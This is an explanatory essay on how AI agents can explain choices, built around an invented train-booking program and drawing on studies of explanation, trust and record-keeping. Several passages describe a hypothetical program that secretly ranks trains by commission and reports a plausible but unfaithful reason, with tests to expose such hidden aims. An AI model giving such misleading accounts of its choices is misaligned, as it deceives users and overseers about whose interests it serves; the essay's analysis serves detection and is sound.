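# What an AI agent must be able to explain about its choices: the option chosen, the reasons, the alternatives, and why not something else

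## What does it mean for an AI agent to explain a choice?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually over several steps. A chatbot might list Friday's trains, while an agent would also compare them, pick one and pay for it. Researchers in different fields define agents differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, leaves the definition open but requires four properties for a system to count as an agent. The system must work with little human oversight, break a high-level objective into smaller steps, change things in the world through software tools, and cope with loosely worded instructions. The paper also cautions that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intentions. The same applies to an agent's "reasons" and "preferences".

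Booking travel is one of the ordinary uses of AI agents. Booking.com's agent, Lola, can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). United Airlines, however, has banned AI agents from booking its flights for travellers, citing security risks and federal rules (CBS News, 2026, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

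An AI agent explains a choice by answering one or more of four questions: what did you choose, why did you prefer it, what alternatives did you consider, and why not this other option? *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) requires such explanations of any agent that plans and acts by itself. For example, a person who has an agent buy a ticket doesn't see how the agent chose it, but can use the answers to judge whether it was a good choice.

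### An invented example: booking a train

Suppose a user asks a travel program to book her a train for Friday. Three trains would suit her, but the program finds only two, because a small operator sells the third on a website the program doesn't search. The program values an hour of her time at 20 euros and books whichever of the two trains has the lower total of fare and time.

| Train | Fare | Journey | Fare plus 20 euros per hour | Found? |
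|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90 euros | 3 hours | 150 euros | Yes |
| With a change | 60 euros | 5 hours | 160 euros | Yes |
| Third train | 55 euros | 4 hours | 135 euros | No |

The agent tells the user that it chose the direct train, which costs 90 euros and takes three hours. She can then check the booking against what she asked for.

The program preferred the direct train because it arrives two hours sooner than the other train the program found and costs only 30 euros more. The program assumed that the user's time is worth 20 euros an hour, which makes the two hours worth 40 euros. The explanation shows her this assumption, so she can correct it. The two trains break even at 15 euros an hour, so she would want the slower one if she values her time at less than that.

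What alternatives did it consider? One, the train with a change.

The answer to "Why not another option?" depends on which option she means. If she means the 60-euro train, the program can answer that it would have saved her 30 euros but taken two hours longer. If she asks about a 55-euro train she saw on a poster, the program has no reason to give against it. The only true answer is that it never found that train, which by its own arithmetic would have come out 15 euros ahead of its choice. A user can't tell from the outside whether an agent rejected an option or missed it.

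When a user asks an agent, "Why did you book the direct train rather than the one with a change?", the *fact* is what the agent did, booking the direct train, and the *foil* is the alternative the user has in mind, the train with a change. Miller (2017) takes both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. People often leave the foil unsaid. If the user asks only "Why the direct train?", the answer she needs depends on whether she expected the cheaper train or a flight.

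A *contrastive explanation* cites what made the difference between the fact and the foil. Here, that is two hours, valued at 20 euros each, against a price difference of 30 euros. It leaves out the features both trains share, which are that they run on Friday, have free seats and reach the right station. A *full explanation* lists all the reasons for the choice without reference to a particular foil, so it would have to include these features too.

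Even in a toy case, an explanation can be much shorter when the question names an alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the terms in which programmers write such agents.) When asked why it fetched the card, the agent gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out of her office and that it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two: it had a card of its own, and it prefers using that one. Winikoff describes the contrast as a filter on the reasons. But the filter can leave out useful information. A user who asks only about the 60-euro train gets a short, accurate answer, but doesn't learn from it that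 the program compared just two trains.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, the program would have booked the train with a change if it had cost less than 50 euros or taken less than four and a half hours. Counterfactual questions are about situations that never arose, unlike contrastive questions, which are about why the agent did what it did rather than an alternative.

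### Explaining one prediction and explaining a series of actions

Much of the research on explainable AI developed around classifiers, which are simpler than agents and return one label for one input. A typical example is the program that Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed to members of the public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. It scores a photograph of a skin lesion for melanoma and displays a map of the pixels that most influenced the score. Such methods are called feature attribution because they credit each part of the input with a share of the output. They are a sensible place to start when explaining a single label, because the viewer wants to know which parts of the picture led to it.

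An agent makes a series of related decisions over time, and each may depend on earlier decisions, what the agent observes now and the future it projects. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who carry feature attribution over to this setting may learn which features influenced a particular action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

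For example, suppose the train program places a free 15-minute hold on a seat, checks the user's calendar, and only then buys the ticket. Feature attribution at the moment of the hold might highlight the words "2 seats left" on the booking page. That could be correct, since the program might not have placed a hold if the page had shown 200 free seats. But a user who wonders why a hold appeared on her account wants to know what it was for and what the program expected to happen next. The hold was meant to keep the seat while the program checked her calendar. The program expected to buy the ticket if she was free, and to let the hold lapse at no charge if she was not. None of this is on the booking page, so even accurate highlighting of that page can't explain it to her.

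Baier and colleagues distinguish three things that can need explaining: the decisions themselves, the algorithm that produced them, and the agent's picture of its environment. The program missed the third train because its picture was incomplete. It weighed the other two options correctly, so explaining how it weighed them would not reveal the third. An agent may also need to explain a change of plan. If the direct train sells out while the program is paying and it buys the slower one, the user needs to know what changed and why the slower train was then the best available. Baier and colleagues add that people more readily attribute aims and beliefs to a system that acts over time, so its explanations may have to use those terms. Such explanations are easy to follow, but they also make it easy to forget that a program produced them.

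### Convincing answers and true ones

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reports what in fact produced the choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on programs that process language, argues that these easily confused properties must be distinguished, because an explanation can have either one without the other.

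In a variation of the invented example, the rail company pays the program's maker a commission on direct trains, and the program ranks trains by commission. Asked for its reason, the program still answers that the direct train saves two hours. That is true, and a user in a hurry will find it convincing, but it is unfaithful because journey time played no part in the choice. Conversely, "It was the first train on the page, and the program stops at the first one with a free seat" might be entirely faithful, but few customers would be happy with it. Miller uses *justification* for an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the system reached it. The commission-driven program presents a justification as an explanation.

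An explanation can misrepresent how a decision was made without anyone intending to deceive. In some systems, one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations people wrote, explains it. This training pushes the second component towards text that resembles a good human explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that nothing guarantees the text matches the decision process. Sometimes there is also a motive. Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to win trust, persuading the listener may matter more than giving the true cause, while the listener wants to understand.

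Reading an explanation carefully does not help much in judging whether it is faithful, that is, whether it shows what drove the system's choice. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot make this judgment, because if they already understood the system, they would not need the explanation. They also imagine a system whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because they could use them to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the highlights would always misrepresent what drove the system.

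A better check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the choice changes. If both journeys are set to three hours, a train program that weighs fare against time will book the 60-euro train, at a total of 120 euros against 150. If it still books the direct train, saving time was not its reason. Tests on real systems are seldom this conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and suggest that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is and whether that is enough for its intended use.

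An explanation can be faithful even when the choice it explains is poor. The original program, without the commission, reports its reasons truthfully but fails to choose the best train.

### Trust that fits the agent

*Competence* is an agent's ability to choose and act well in a given kind of task. The original program is competent at comparing trains but less competent at finding them. *Trustworthiness* is whether the agent deserves to be relied on, which depends on its aims and honesty as well as its competence. The commission-driven program might search every website in Europe and still be untrustworthy, because it serves someone else's interest and misstates its reasons. Researchers who study trust between people have long made this distinction. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, in which trustworthiness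 consists of ability, benevolence and integrity.

Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the agent, and it can be higher or lower than the agent's reliability justifies. *Calibrated trust* is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. For the original program, that means accepting its pick among the trains it lists and looking elsewhere for trains it may have missed. A user who trusts it too much pays 35 euros extra to save one hour, which is worth 20 euros by the program's own valuation. A user who trusts it too little repeats every comparison by hand, so the agent saves her no work.

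An explanation is not good just because it makes people trust the agent more. Ventura and colleagues say that higher trust is not desirable in itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, without weighing its content.

Practice alone may not correct such errors. In the skin-lesion study, 418 people in the United Kingdom each judged 15 cases, and their trust did not come to match the program's performance more closely as they did more of them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The assigned answer was always right for some participants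 and always wrong for others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, participants relied on the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that without feedback, a good record made an adviser no more persuasive.

The train traveller is normally in that second position. Her ticket is valid, the train arrives, and she never hears of the 55-euro seat. A truthful list of the trains the program compared would at least let her notice that it had compared only two.

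## Which questions do people want an agent to answer?

Since the 1970s, researchers have listed the questions a program should be able to answer about its own behaviour. Some worked from their own idea of what users would want to know, others from what existing methods could answer. Fewer studies put a system in front of people and recorded what they asked. "Why?" is on every list below, usually near the top, but makes up only about a tenth of the questions in two of the sets collected from users.

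### Lists that researchers drew up

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on infectious diseases. It applied if-then rules that its designers had obtained from specialists, and it asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands the doctor could type during this questioning, WHY and HOW. In the paper's sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help it determine the organism's category. It lists three facts it has already established and the rule it is trying to apply, under which an infection caught outside hospital would point strongly to one family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program explains that it needs the category to identify the organism. The doctor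 can use HOW to ask where one of the established facts came from. The program then cites the rule it used, or answers "You said so" if the doctor supplied the fact.

A doctor using MYCIN's WHY was therefore asking for the purpose of a step, much as the train traveller might ask why a hold had appeared on her account. This was not quite the question "Why did you prefer it?" For questions about conclusions, MYCIN had a separate component that accepted typed English. A doctor could ask what the organism was, how the program knew, whether it had considered another organism and why it had ruled one out. In one example, the doctor asks whether the organism is a streptococcus. MYCIN answers no and lists eight candidates with a certainty figure for each, from 0.74 for E. coli to 0.02 for salmonella. To explain why it had not reached a conclusion, MYCIN reported what had stopped the rules that would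 have led to it. It could thus answer all four questions in some form. Scott and colleagues compiled their list by trying to anticipate every type of question a user might ask.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up the subject in 2016 with a funding programme for explainable AI. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation to prospective bidders, set out six questions that users of current systems could not get answered:

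- why the system did what it did
- why it did not do something different
- in which situations it succeeds
- in which situations it fails
- when a user can trust it
- how a user can correct its mistakes

Only the first two questions are about a particular choice. The next three are about what to expect from the system in future, which suits the users Gunning had in mind. One was an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions, then reads an explanation of their behaviour to decide which tasks to delegate next time. Gunning was less committed to the question about correcting errors. The slides qualify that aim with "perhaps" and list it as extra credit in the evaluation.

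Lim and Dey had built an earlier list of questions about context-aware software, which senses its surroundings and adapts to them, as a phone does if it silences itself in a meeting. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports that Lim and Dey gave people scenarios involving such software, collected their questions online and sorted them into types. The types cover the software's inputs and outputs, why, why not, how, what else, what if, how certain the software is and how to control it. The work is partly a user study, although the people who supplied the questions were responding to scenarios.

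Liao and colleagues started from the algorithms instead. They surveyed the methods available for explaining machine-learning models, worked out which question each method could answer, and added three categories of descriptive information. This gave them nine categories:

- input, such as the data the system learned from
- output, meaning the kind of result the system gives
- performance
- how the system works overall
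- why it made this prediction
- why it did not make a different one
- what if something changed
- what would have to change to get a different prediction
- what could change without altering the prediction

They then took the list to 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who worked on products such as clinical decision support and supply-chain tools. In interviews of up to an hour, the designers recalled what their users had asked and went through the categories on cards. The researchers extracted 170 user questions, and 124 fitted the categories. They set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product and grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms, including questions about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean.

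The designers often ranked the card about particular predictions at the top. But Liao and colleagues had put "why" and "why not" on the same card to save time, so the ranking can't show which mattered more. Several designers complained that the methods available to them answered only "why". In one designer's tool for managing sales inventory, an explanation method could attribute a poor sales forecast to a garment's boot cut, but it couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they heard about users only through designers, all from one company and mostly working on high-stakes products, where people may want more explanation than usual.

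The list closest to the subject of agents comes from Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*. They wrote it for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions from a model of the world, and they presented it as a contribution to the problem DARPA had raised. In slightly shortened form, their six questions are:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
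3. Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan at this point?
6. Why do I not need to replan at this point?

The last two questions arise while a plan is under way. A traveller whose train is sold out needs a new plan, while one whose train has only changed platform may still want to know why the plan doesn't need to change.

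Fox and colleagues treat a request for an explanation as an attempt to get at something the questioner believes the system knows and she does not. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is therefore no answer, since she knew that already. They also observe that "Why did you do that?" can mean two things. In a long plan, the user may simply not see what a step is for. They cite a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that the network could cope with demand in the evening. In a short plan, the user can see what each step does, and "why?" more likely means "I would have done something else". Their first question then turns into their second. (They propose to answer the second by forcing the user's action into the plan and planning again from there.)

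| List | What did you choose? | Why did you prefer it? | What alternatives did you consider? | Why not this other option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN (Scott and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, as "how do you know?" | Yes | Yes |
| DARPA (Gunning) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lim and Dey | Yes | Yes | Unclear: one type is "what else" | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues | No: "output" is about the kind of result | Yes | No | Yes |
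| Fox and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Three of the five lists leave out the question of what the system chose, presumably because their makers assumed the user could see it. That assumption is reasonable for a melanoma score on a screen, but not for an agent whose work the user can't see. Even fewer lists include the question of what the alternatives were. That question hardly arises for a classifier, which picks from a fixed set of labels, and Liao and colleagues took their categories largely from methods for explaining classifiers. But an agent that has to search for its options may miss some, and users can ask "why not?" only about options they have thought of.

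### What people asked

The largest collection of questions here comes from *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), a study of household robots. In the study, 100 people recruited online each watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding shirts and cooking shrimp, and read two written logs of a robot's day. After each scenario, participants wrote two questions they would want the robot to answer about what they had seen and two more that such a robot should be able to answer. They also rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. The instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself, and ruled out general ones such as what the weather was like.

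This produced 1,893 usable questions, which one researcher sorted into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them. The largest category, with 21.4% of the questions, covered details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in the salad. Questions about its capabilities made up 12.6%, and assessments of how the task had gone made up 10.7%. Why-questions came fourth, with 9.8%.

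Of the 190 why-questions, 87 asked only why the robot had done something. Another 33 named an alternative, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?", and 21 asked why the robot had not done some additional task. These last two groups, 54 questions with an explicit contrast, make up 28% of the why-questions but just under 3% of the whole collection. The rest of the why-questions were about failures or the order of actions. Some questions in other categories were similar. "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" went into a category for how the robot decided, which made up 5.4% of the collection. A robot could answer it by describing a procedure or by giving its reasons for preferring an orange to the other fruit on the table. No category corresponds to "What alternatives did you consider?"

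Participants gave the highest importance ratings, 4.01 on average after statistical adjustment, to questions about potential problems, such as what would happen if the robot dropped a piece of clothing and how it would detect its own mistakes. Why-questions scored 3.58, the second-lowest rating, just above questions about the robot's supposed mental states at 3.53. Wachowiak and colleagues scored why-questions as a single group, so there is no separate figure for "why not" questions. The difference of 0.43 between potential problems and why-questions is statistically significant but not large. It is smaller than the variation between participants in how highly they rated questions in general, which had a standard deviation of 0.58.

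*Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, by Penney, Dodge and colleagues, reports a similar share of why-questions among people watching a computer game. The researchers recruited 20 students with experience of StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies in real time. In pairs, the students watched a recording of a 16-minute match and tried to understand the decisions of one player, which the researchers said was an AI system. The students could pause, rewind and inspect any building or unit. The researchers counted the questions the students asked each other.

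Of 202 questions, 148 asked what was happening or had happened. Only 14 asked why a player had done something and 7 why a player had not, together about 10%. This surprised Penney and colleagues, because Lim and Dey had found that "why" and "why not" were the questions people most wanted answered. To check whether their students were unusual, Penney and colleagues analysed professional commentary on two other matches, and found that about half of the commentators' explanations answered "what" questions. They also cite earlier research on smart homes, in which users were strongly interested in "what" questions and little else.

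These figures need some caution. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the totals largely reflect four people. The count includes questions about both players. The supposed AI system was a human professional, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough, though the students generally believed it was an AI. Because the students were asking each other, they may have kept to questions that a partner had some chance of answering.

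Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, set out to see whether the list that Liao and colleagues had tested with designers would fit actual users. They watched 12 art historians use a program that searches museum collections for visually similar images. Each spent about 25 minutes on a search for their own research, thinking aloud, and nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. The researchers then tried to match what the art historians had said to the 49 questions on the list, and had to add 11:

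- Two were about the interface: what the system can do, and what a particular button or control does.
- Two were about settings that the user can change: how a setting affects the results, and what the system would predict with a different setting.
- Four were about the results: where an item comes from, what range of material the results can cover, how many there can be, and why the system shows certain items before the user has done anything.
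- Two were about change: how updates have affected the system, and whether it learns from this user's actions.
- One was about who made the system and who is responsible for it, which the art historians asked often.

None of the additions is a why-not question, but the original list already had a place for those, so the art historians may still have asked them. A participant who asks how many images from a particular museum the program could recommend wants to know what the program had to choose from. A train traveller might similarly ask which operators' websites the program searches. The art historians' questions about range and number come close to "What alternatives did you consider?", and unlike most of the researchers' lists, they came from people in the middle of their own work.

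### Why so few people asked "why?"

The robot study is weak evidence that designers can neglect "why", because its participants mostly saw a robot do roughly what anyone would expect. The videos came from laboratories and companies showing off what their robots could do. A few of the written logs mentioned mishaps, such as a broken plate, but Wachowiak and colleagues say that videos of errors and breaches of social norms still need to be added.

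People are more likely to ask why when an agent does something unexpected. About half of the why and why-not questions in the StarCraft study followed an event the students had not expected, or the absence of one they had expected. One student noticed a large group of soldiers standing in a corner and asked, "Why didn't they send the big army they had?" Two pairs asked no such questions and remarked that the player was doing the standard things. Lim and Dey also found that unexpected behaviour increased the demand for "why" explanations. The designers Liao and colleagues interviewed said their products' users tended to ask for reasons when a result looked abnormal.

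So the 9.8% is probably too low for when an agent does something odd, which is also when its user most needs to judge it. It is hard to tell how much too low, because the evidence on surprise consists of about ten StarCraft questions, designers' recollections and an older study of a different kind of software. A better test would show people the same robot doing the same job well and badly, and compare their questions.

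People also want reasons when they have to decide what to do, even if nothing has surprised them. One of the designers worked on a supply-chain tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users need to know why a delivery will be late even when they believe the prediction, because they can do nothing about bad weather but may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. In the robot study, the kitchen didn't belong to the participants, and nothing they did next depended on the answer.

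The low importance score is harder to dismiss, because participants were rating questions they had chosen to ask. But a person who asks why a robot put the eggs in the fridge can reasonably call the answer unimportant, and might rate a why-question much higher after finding the eggs in the washing machine.

The robot study is clearer evidence that people want to know what the agent did. Questions about execution details made up 36% of those prompted by written logs but only 16% of those prompted by videos. The logs recorded only that the robot had cleaned the dishes or the windows, while the videos showed how it did the work. People apparently ask first for the facts they haven't seen. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that reading the logs is like being a supervisor who returns after the robot has finished. Someone who delegates a booking to an agent is usually in the same position. The 76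 participants who knew little about robots devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details, against 15.7% for the 24 who knew more. The more experienced group asked more about how the robot decides and how it would handle difficulties.

People also need the facts first because they can't ask for the reason behind an action they haven't noticed or understood. When some of the StarCraft students saw strange moves, they asked what was happening rather than why. One, for example, asked whether a player was expanding. An agent that acts out of sight may have to tell the user what it chose before the user can think of any of the other questions.

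The four questions largely leave out the ones that participants rated highest. "What would you do if the direct train were sold out?" is about a choice the agent has not yet made, and an account of Friday's booking may not answer it. Gunning's "When do you fail?" has the same purpose. The four questions suit someone judging a past choice, but someone deciding whether to hand over the next task also wants to know how the agent copes when things go wrong, and will need other evidence for that, such as its record on similar tasks.

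The designers repeatedly ranked performance as the lowest category, but the robot study's participants often asked how a task had gone. The designers were probably thinking of accuracy percentages, which they found lay users struggled to interpret, while the participants wanted to know whether the food was cooked enough to be safe. A user can't tell from an agent's 94% success rate whether a particular ticket is valid.

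All of these studies record what people ask for, not whether the answers help them judge an agent. People may well benefit from answers they would not think to request.

### What European law entitles a person to ask

European law gives people a right to some of these answers, but it mainly protects people a system makes decisions about, rather than people who have an agent act for them. In case C-203/22, a mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The customer must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might suffice to say how far different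 data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. That July, an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (2026) in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use it before December 2027. Neither right expressly includes a list of the alternatives the system considered, and an ordinary train booking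 is unlikely to be serious enough for either to apply.

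## What does each answer reveal, and what must the agent record to give it?

The list of alternatives that European law leaves out is central to what Langley and colleagues require of an agent. Their main example is a military robot that plans a mission, carries it out with little or no human contact, and then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. They expect this to be far harder than explaining single choices as they arise. An agent that can do it has four abilities:

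- It can explain the decisions it made while planning. This includes the alternatives it considered, its reasons for choosing one over the others, and what it expected from each.
- It can report what it did, in as much detail as the listener wants, and relate its actions to its goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and can suggest what would have been better in hindsight.
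- It can put all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

"What did you choose?" belongs to the second ability, and the other three questions belong to the first. The first ability also covers what the agent expected from each option, including the ones it rejected, though none of the four questions addresses this directly.

Langley and colleagues argue that such an agent must represent its plans, choices and criteria in a form it can translate for people. They say it also needs an episodic memory, a store of particular events, that holds the options it examined and its reasons for choosing among them, and a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that memory and report it. They compare the memory to the "think-aloud" records that the psychologists Newell and Simon made in the 1960s and 1970s of people talking through problems as they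 solved them. In 2017 they knew of no system with all four abilities. Two earlier programs for simulated combat had recorded their decisions and answered questions about them, but they reacted to events by following stored knowledge and did not make their own plans.

### Four faulty train bookings

Suppose that four versions of the train program each book the direct train, at 90 euros, when another train would have suited the user better. Each version has a different fault. (The third train exists only in the version that misses it.)

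| Fault | What went wrong | True total, direct train | True total, better train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aim | The program values an hour at 20 euros, but the user values it at 10 | 120 euros | 110 euros (with a change) |
| False belief | The program uses an old fare of 60 euros for the train with a change, which now costs 45 | 150 euros | 145 euros (with a change) |
| Missed option | The program doesn't search the website that sells the third train | 150 euros | 135 euros (third train) |
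| Misjudged outcome | The program expects the direct train to take the scheduled three hours, but on Fridays it usually takes four | 170 euros | 160 euros (with a change) |

When asked what they chose, all four versions correctly answer that they chose the direct train for 90 euros. This answer can reveal a mistake in carrying out the choice, such as booking a ticket for Saturday, but it can't reveal any of the faults in the table.

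All four versions also give the same answer to "Why did you choose this?", which is that the direct train saves two hours, worth 40 euros, and costs only 30 euros more. The user with the wrong-aim version can spot the fault because she knows what her own time is worth. The other three users have little to help them spot it, because the program's reasoning is sound and the error is in a fare, a list of trains or a journey time that the answer assumes.

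The answer to "What alternatives did you consider?" can reveal an option the agent missed. If the program names only one train, a user who has seen the poster for another knows that the search was incomplete. A list of the websites the program searched would help a user who hasn't seen the poster.

The answer to "Why not the train with a change?" reveals that the program used an old fare. The program answers that this train costs 60 euros and takes five hours. The user can see it on sale for 45, so she knows where the program went wrong. The answer to "why?" already implied the 60-euro fare, but she would have had to subtract 30 from 90 to notice.

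In each case the user needs a fact from outside the program, such as her own preferences or the current fare. Which fact she can compare depends on the question. If the agent misjudged the outcome, that fact may not exist until the train arrives on Friday.

### Why expectations are the easiest part to check

Testing a stated reason takes an experiment, such as changing the journey times. The user needs only a clock to test the program's prediction of a three-hour journey. She doesn't have to understand the program or trust its explanation. But the program must state the prediction before the journey, and precisely enough that the journey could prove it wrong. "A reasonably quick trip" is too vague because it would fit almost any arrival time.

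One late train proves little, since any forecast can be wrong by chance. But if the direct train takes more than three and a half hours on most Fridays, the program's forecasts are costing the user money, because the slower train is then the better choice. She can also look up when the slower train arrived, since it ran without her. Many decisions don't allow this comparison. If an agent rejects a job applicant, the employer never learns how well that person would have done, so the agent's expectations about rejected options are much harder to check than those about the chosen one.

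Some agents make this comparison themselves. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews a design in which the planner produces each plan along with the conditions it expects while the agent carries out that plan. A second component compares these conditions with what the agent observes and looks for an explanation when they differ. The cause may be a flawed model of how the world works, a mistaken observation or some hidden factor, so a failed expectation shows that something was wrong but not what. If the direct train arrives an hour late, the program may have forecast badly or used last year's timetable, and only a record of what it relied on can show which of these happened.

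Expectations can also explain strange behaviour. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained programs to play blackjack, in which a player draws cards and loses by going over 21. One program, which had learned from a small, fixed set of past games, stopped drawing too early. Its expected outcomes showed that it did so because it overestimated its chance of going over 21 with another card.

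### Evidence about competence, aims and honesty

The answers reveal more about some parts of trustworthiness than others. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines three parts: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit to yourself. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, which includes acting in line with what you say.

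Mayer and colleagues argue that each of the three can be high while another is low. Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. An honest mentor who doesn't know the company can't help her much. A capable and honest mentor may still have no particular attachment to her, and might use her admission of a mistake to benefit the company at her expense.

Their model is about people. A program has no goodwill, so an agent's benevolence has to be judged by whose interests its choices serve. The false belief, the missed option and the misjudged outcome are all failures of ability. The wrong aim is harder to classify. The program may value an hour at 20 euros because nobody gave it another figure, or because a high value favours expensive tickets on which its maker earns a commission. Its answers may be identical in both cases, so a better test is to tell it that an hour is worth 10 euros. If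 the old figure was only a mistake, it should now book the train with a change. If it gives a new reason for the direct train instead, the user should suspect that it serves someone else.

The four answers are therefore better evidence about competence than about aims. The user can check a fare or an arrival time elsewhere, but whoever profits from a hidden aim also has a motive to make the program misreport it. She can still check whether the program's actions match its explanations. If its stated value for an hour is 20 euros, it should never pay 30 euros to save an hour, and a single booking that does so is a warning. A bias towards commission may take much longer to appear if each booking is defensible on its own. Mayer and colleagues similarly propose that, between people, integrity matters most early in a relationship and benevolence matters more as one person gains experience of the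 other.

One of the tests that Langley and colleagues suggest is whether people can predict an agent's behaviour after hearing its explanations. This is a reasonable test of understanding, but it doesn't show that the agent can be trusted. Mayer and colleagues point out that a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, yet nobody would trust him with bad news. Similarly, a user who can predict that the program will always pick the train with the highest commission understands it well, but should stop using it.

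### What to store at the moment of choice

To answer all four questions about the Friday booking, and to let the user check the answers, the train program would need to store:

- the request as it understood it, including the value of 20 euros an hour
- the websites it searched and the trains it found there
- each train's fare and journey time, with the source and the time it read them
- the arrival time it expected for each train
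- the totals, and the rule it used to choose between them
- the purchase it made and the booking site's reply

*From Features to Actions* supports much of this list. In it, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining why an agent took one action over the others available requires a record of those actions and of the agent's state at the time, including its memory, retrieved evidence and earlier observations. They also had a language model review the logs of agents on two sets of test tasks, one of them airline customer service, without telling it which runs had succeeded. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. An agent with this fault might change a passenger's flight and then carry on as if she still held the old ticket. The comparison doesn't prove that the inconsistency caused the failures, but it is a good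 reason to record what the agent took to be true at each step.

The most detailed proposal for such a record is the Minimal Explanation Packet, described in *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation. The packet contains a short summary of the plan with its main decision points and rejected alternatives, references to the evidence, and the inputs, outputs and errors of every software tool the agent used. It also lists any safety rules that applied and any disparities between groups of people, and includes digital signatures, timestamps and an estimate of the energy used. Before releasing a decision, the system checks the signatures and checks that the plan matches the logged actions. If a check fails, it alerts a person and reverses the decision.

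These checks could catch an agent that misreports its actions. The packet would be less helpful for answering "why not?". In the survey's example, the entry for rejected alternatives contains only the name of a web-search tool, with no reason for rejecting it and no expected result. Raza and colleagues did not test the packet on a working system.

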